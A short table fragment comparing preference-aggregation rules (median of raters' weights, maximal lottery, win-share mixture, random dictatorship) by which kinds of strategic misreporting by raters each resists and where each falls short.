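| Median of raters' weights | Process | Nearly all misreporting, if features vary independently | Can go against the average when preferences are lopsided |
| Maximal lottery | Output | Exaggeration, and burying when no lie can create a cycle | Lies that create or exploit a cycle |
| Mixture based on win shares | Output | Exaggeration beyond one vote per comparison | Burying a compromise answer |
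| Random dictatorship with fixed shares | Output | All misreporting | Gives up compromises and ignores strength of feeling |
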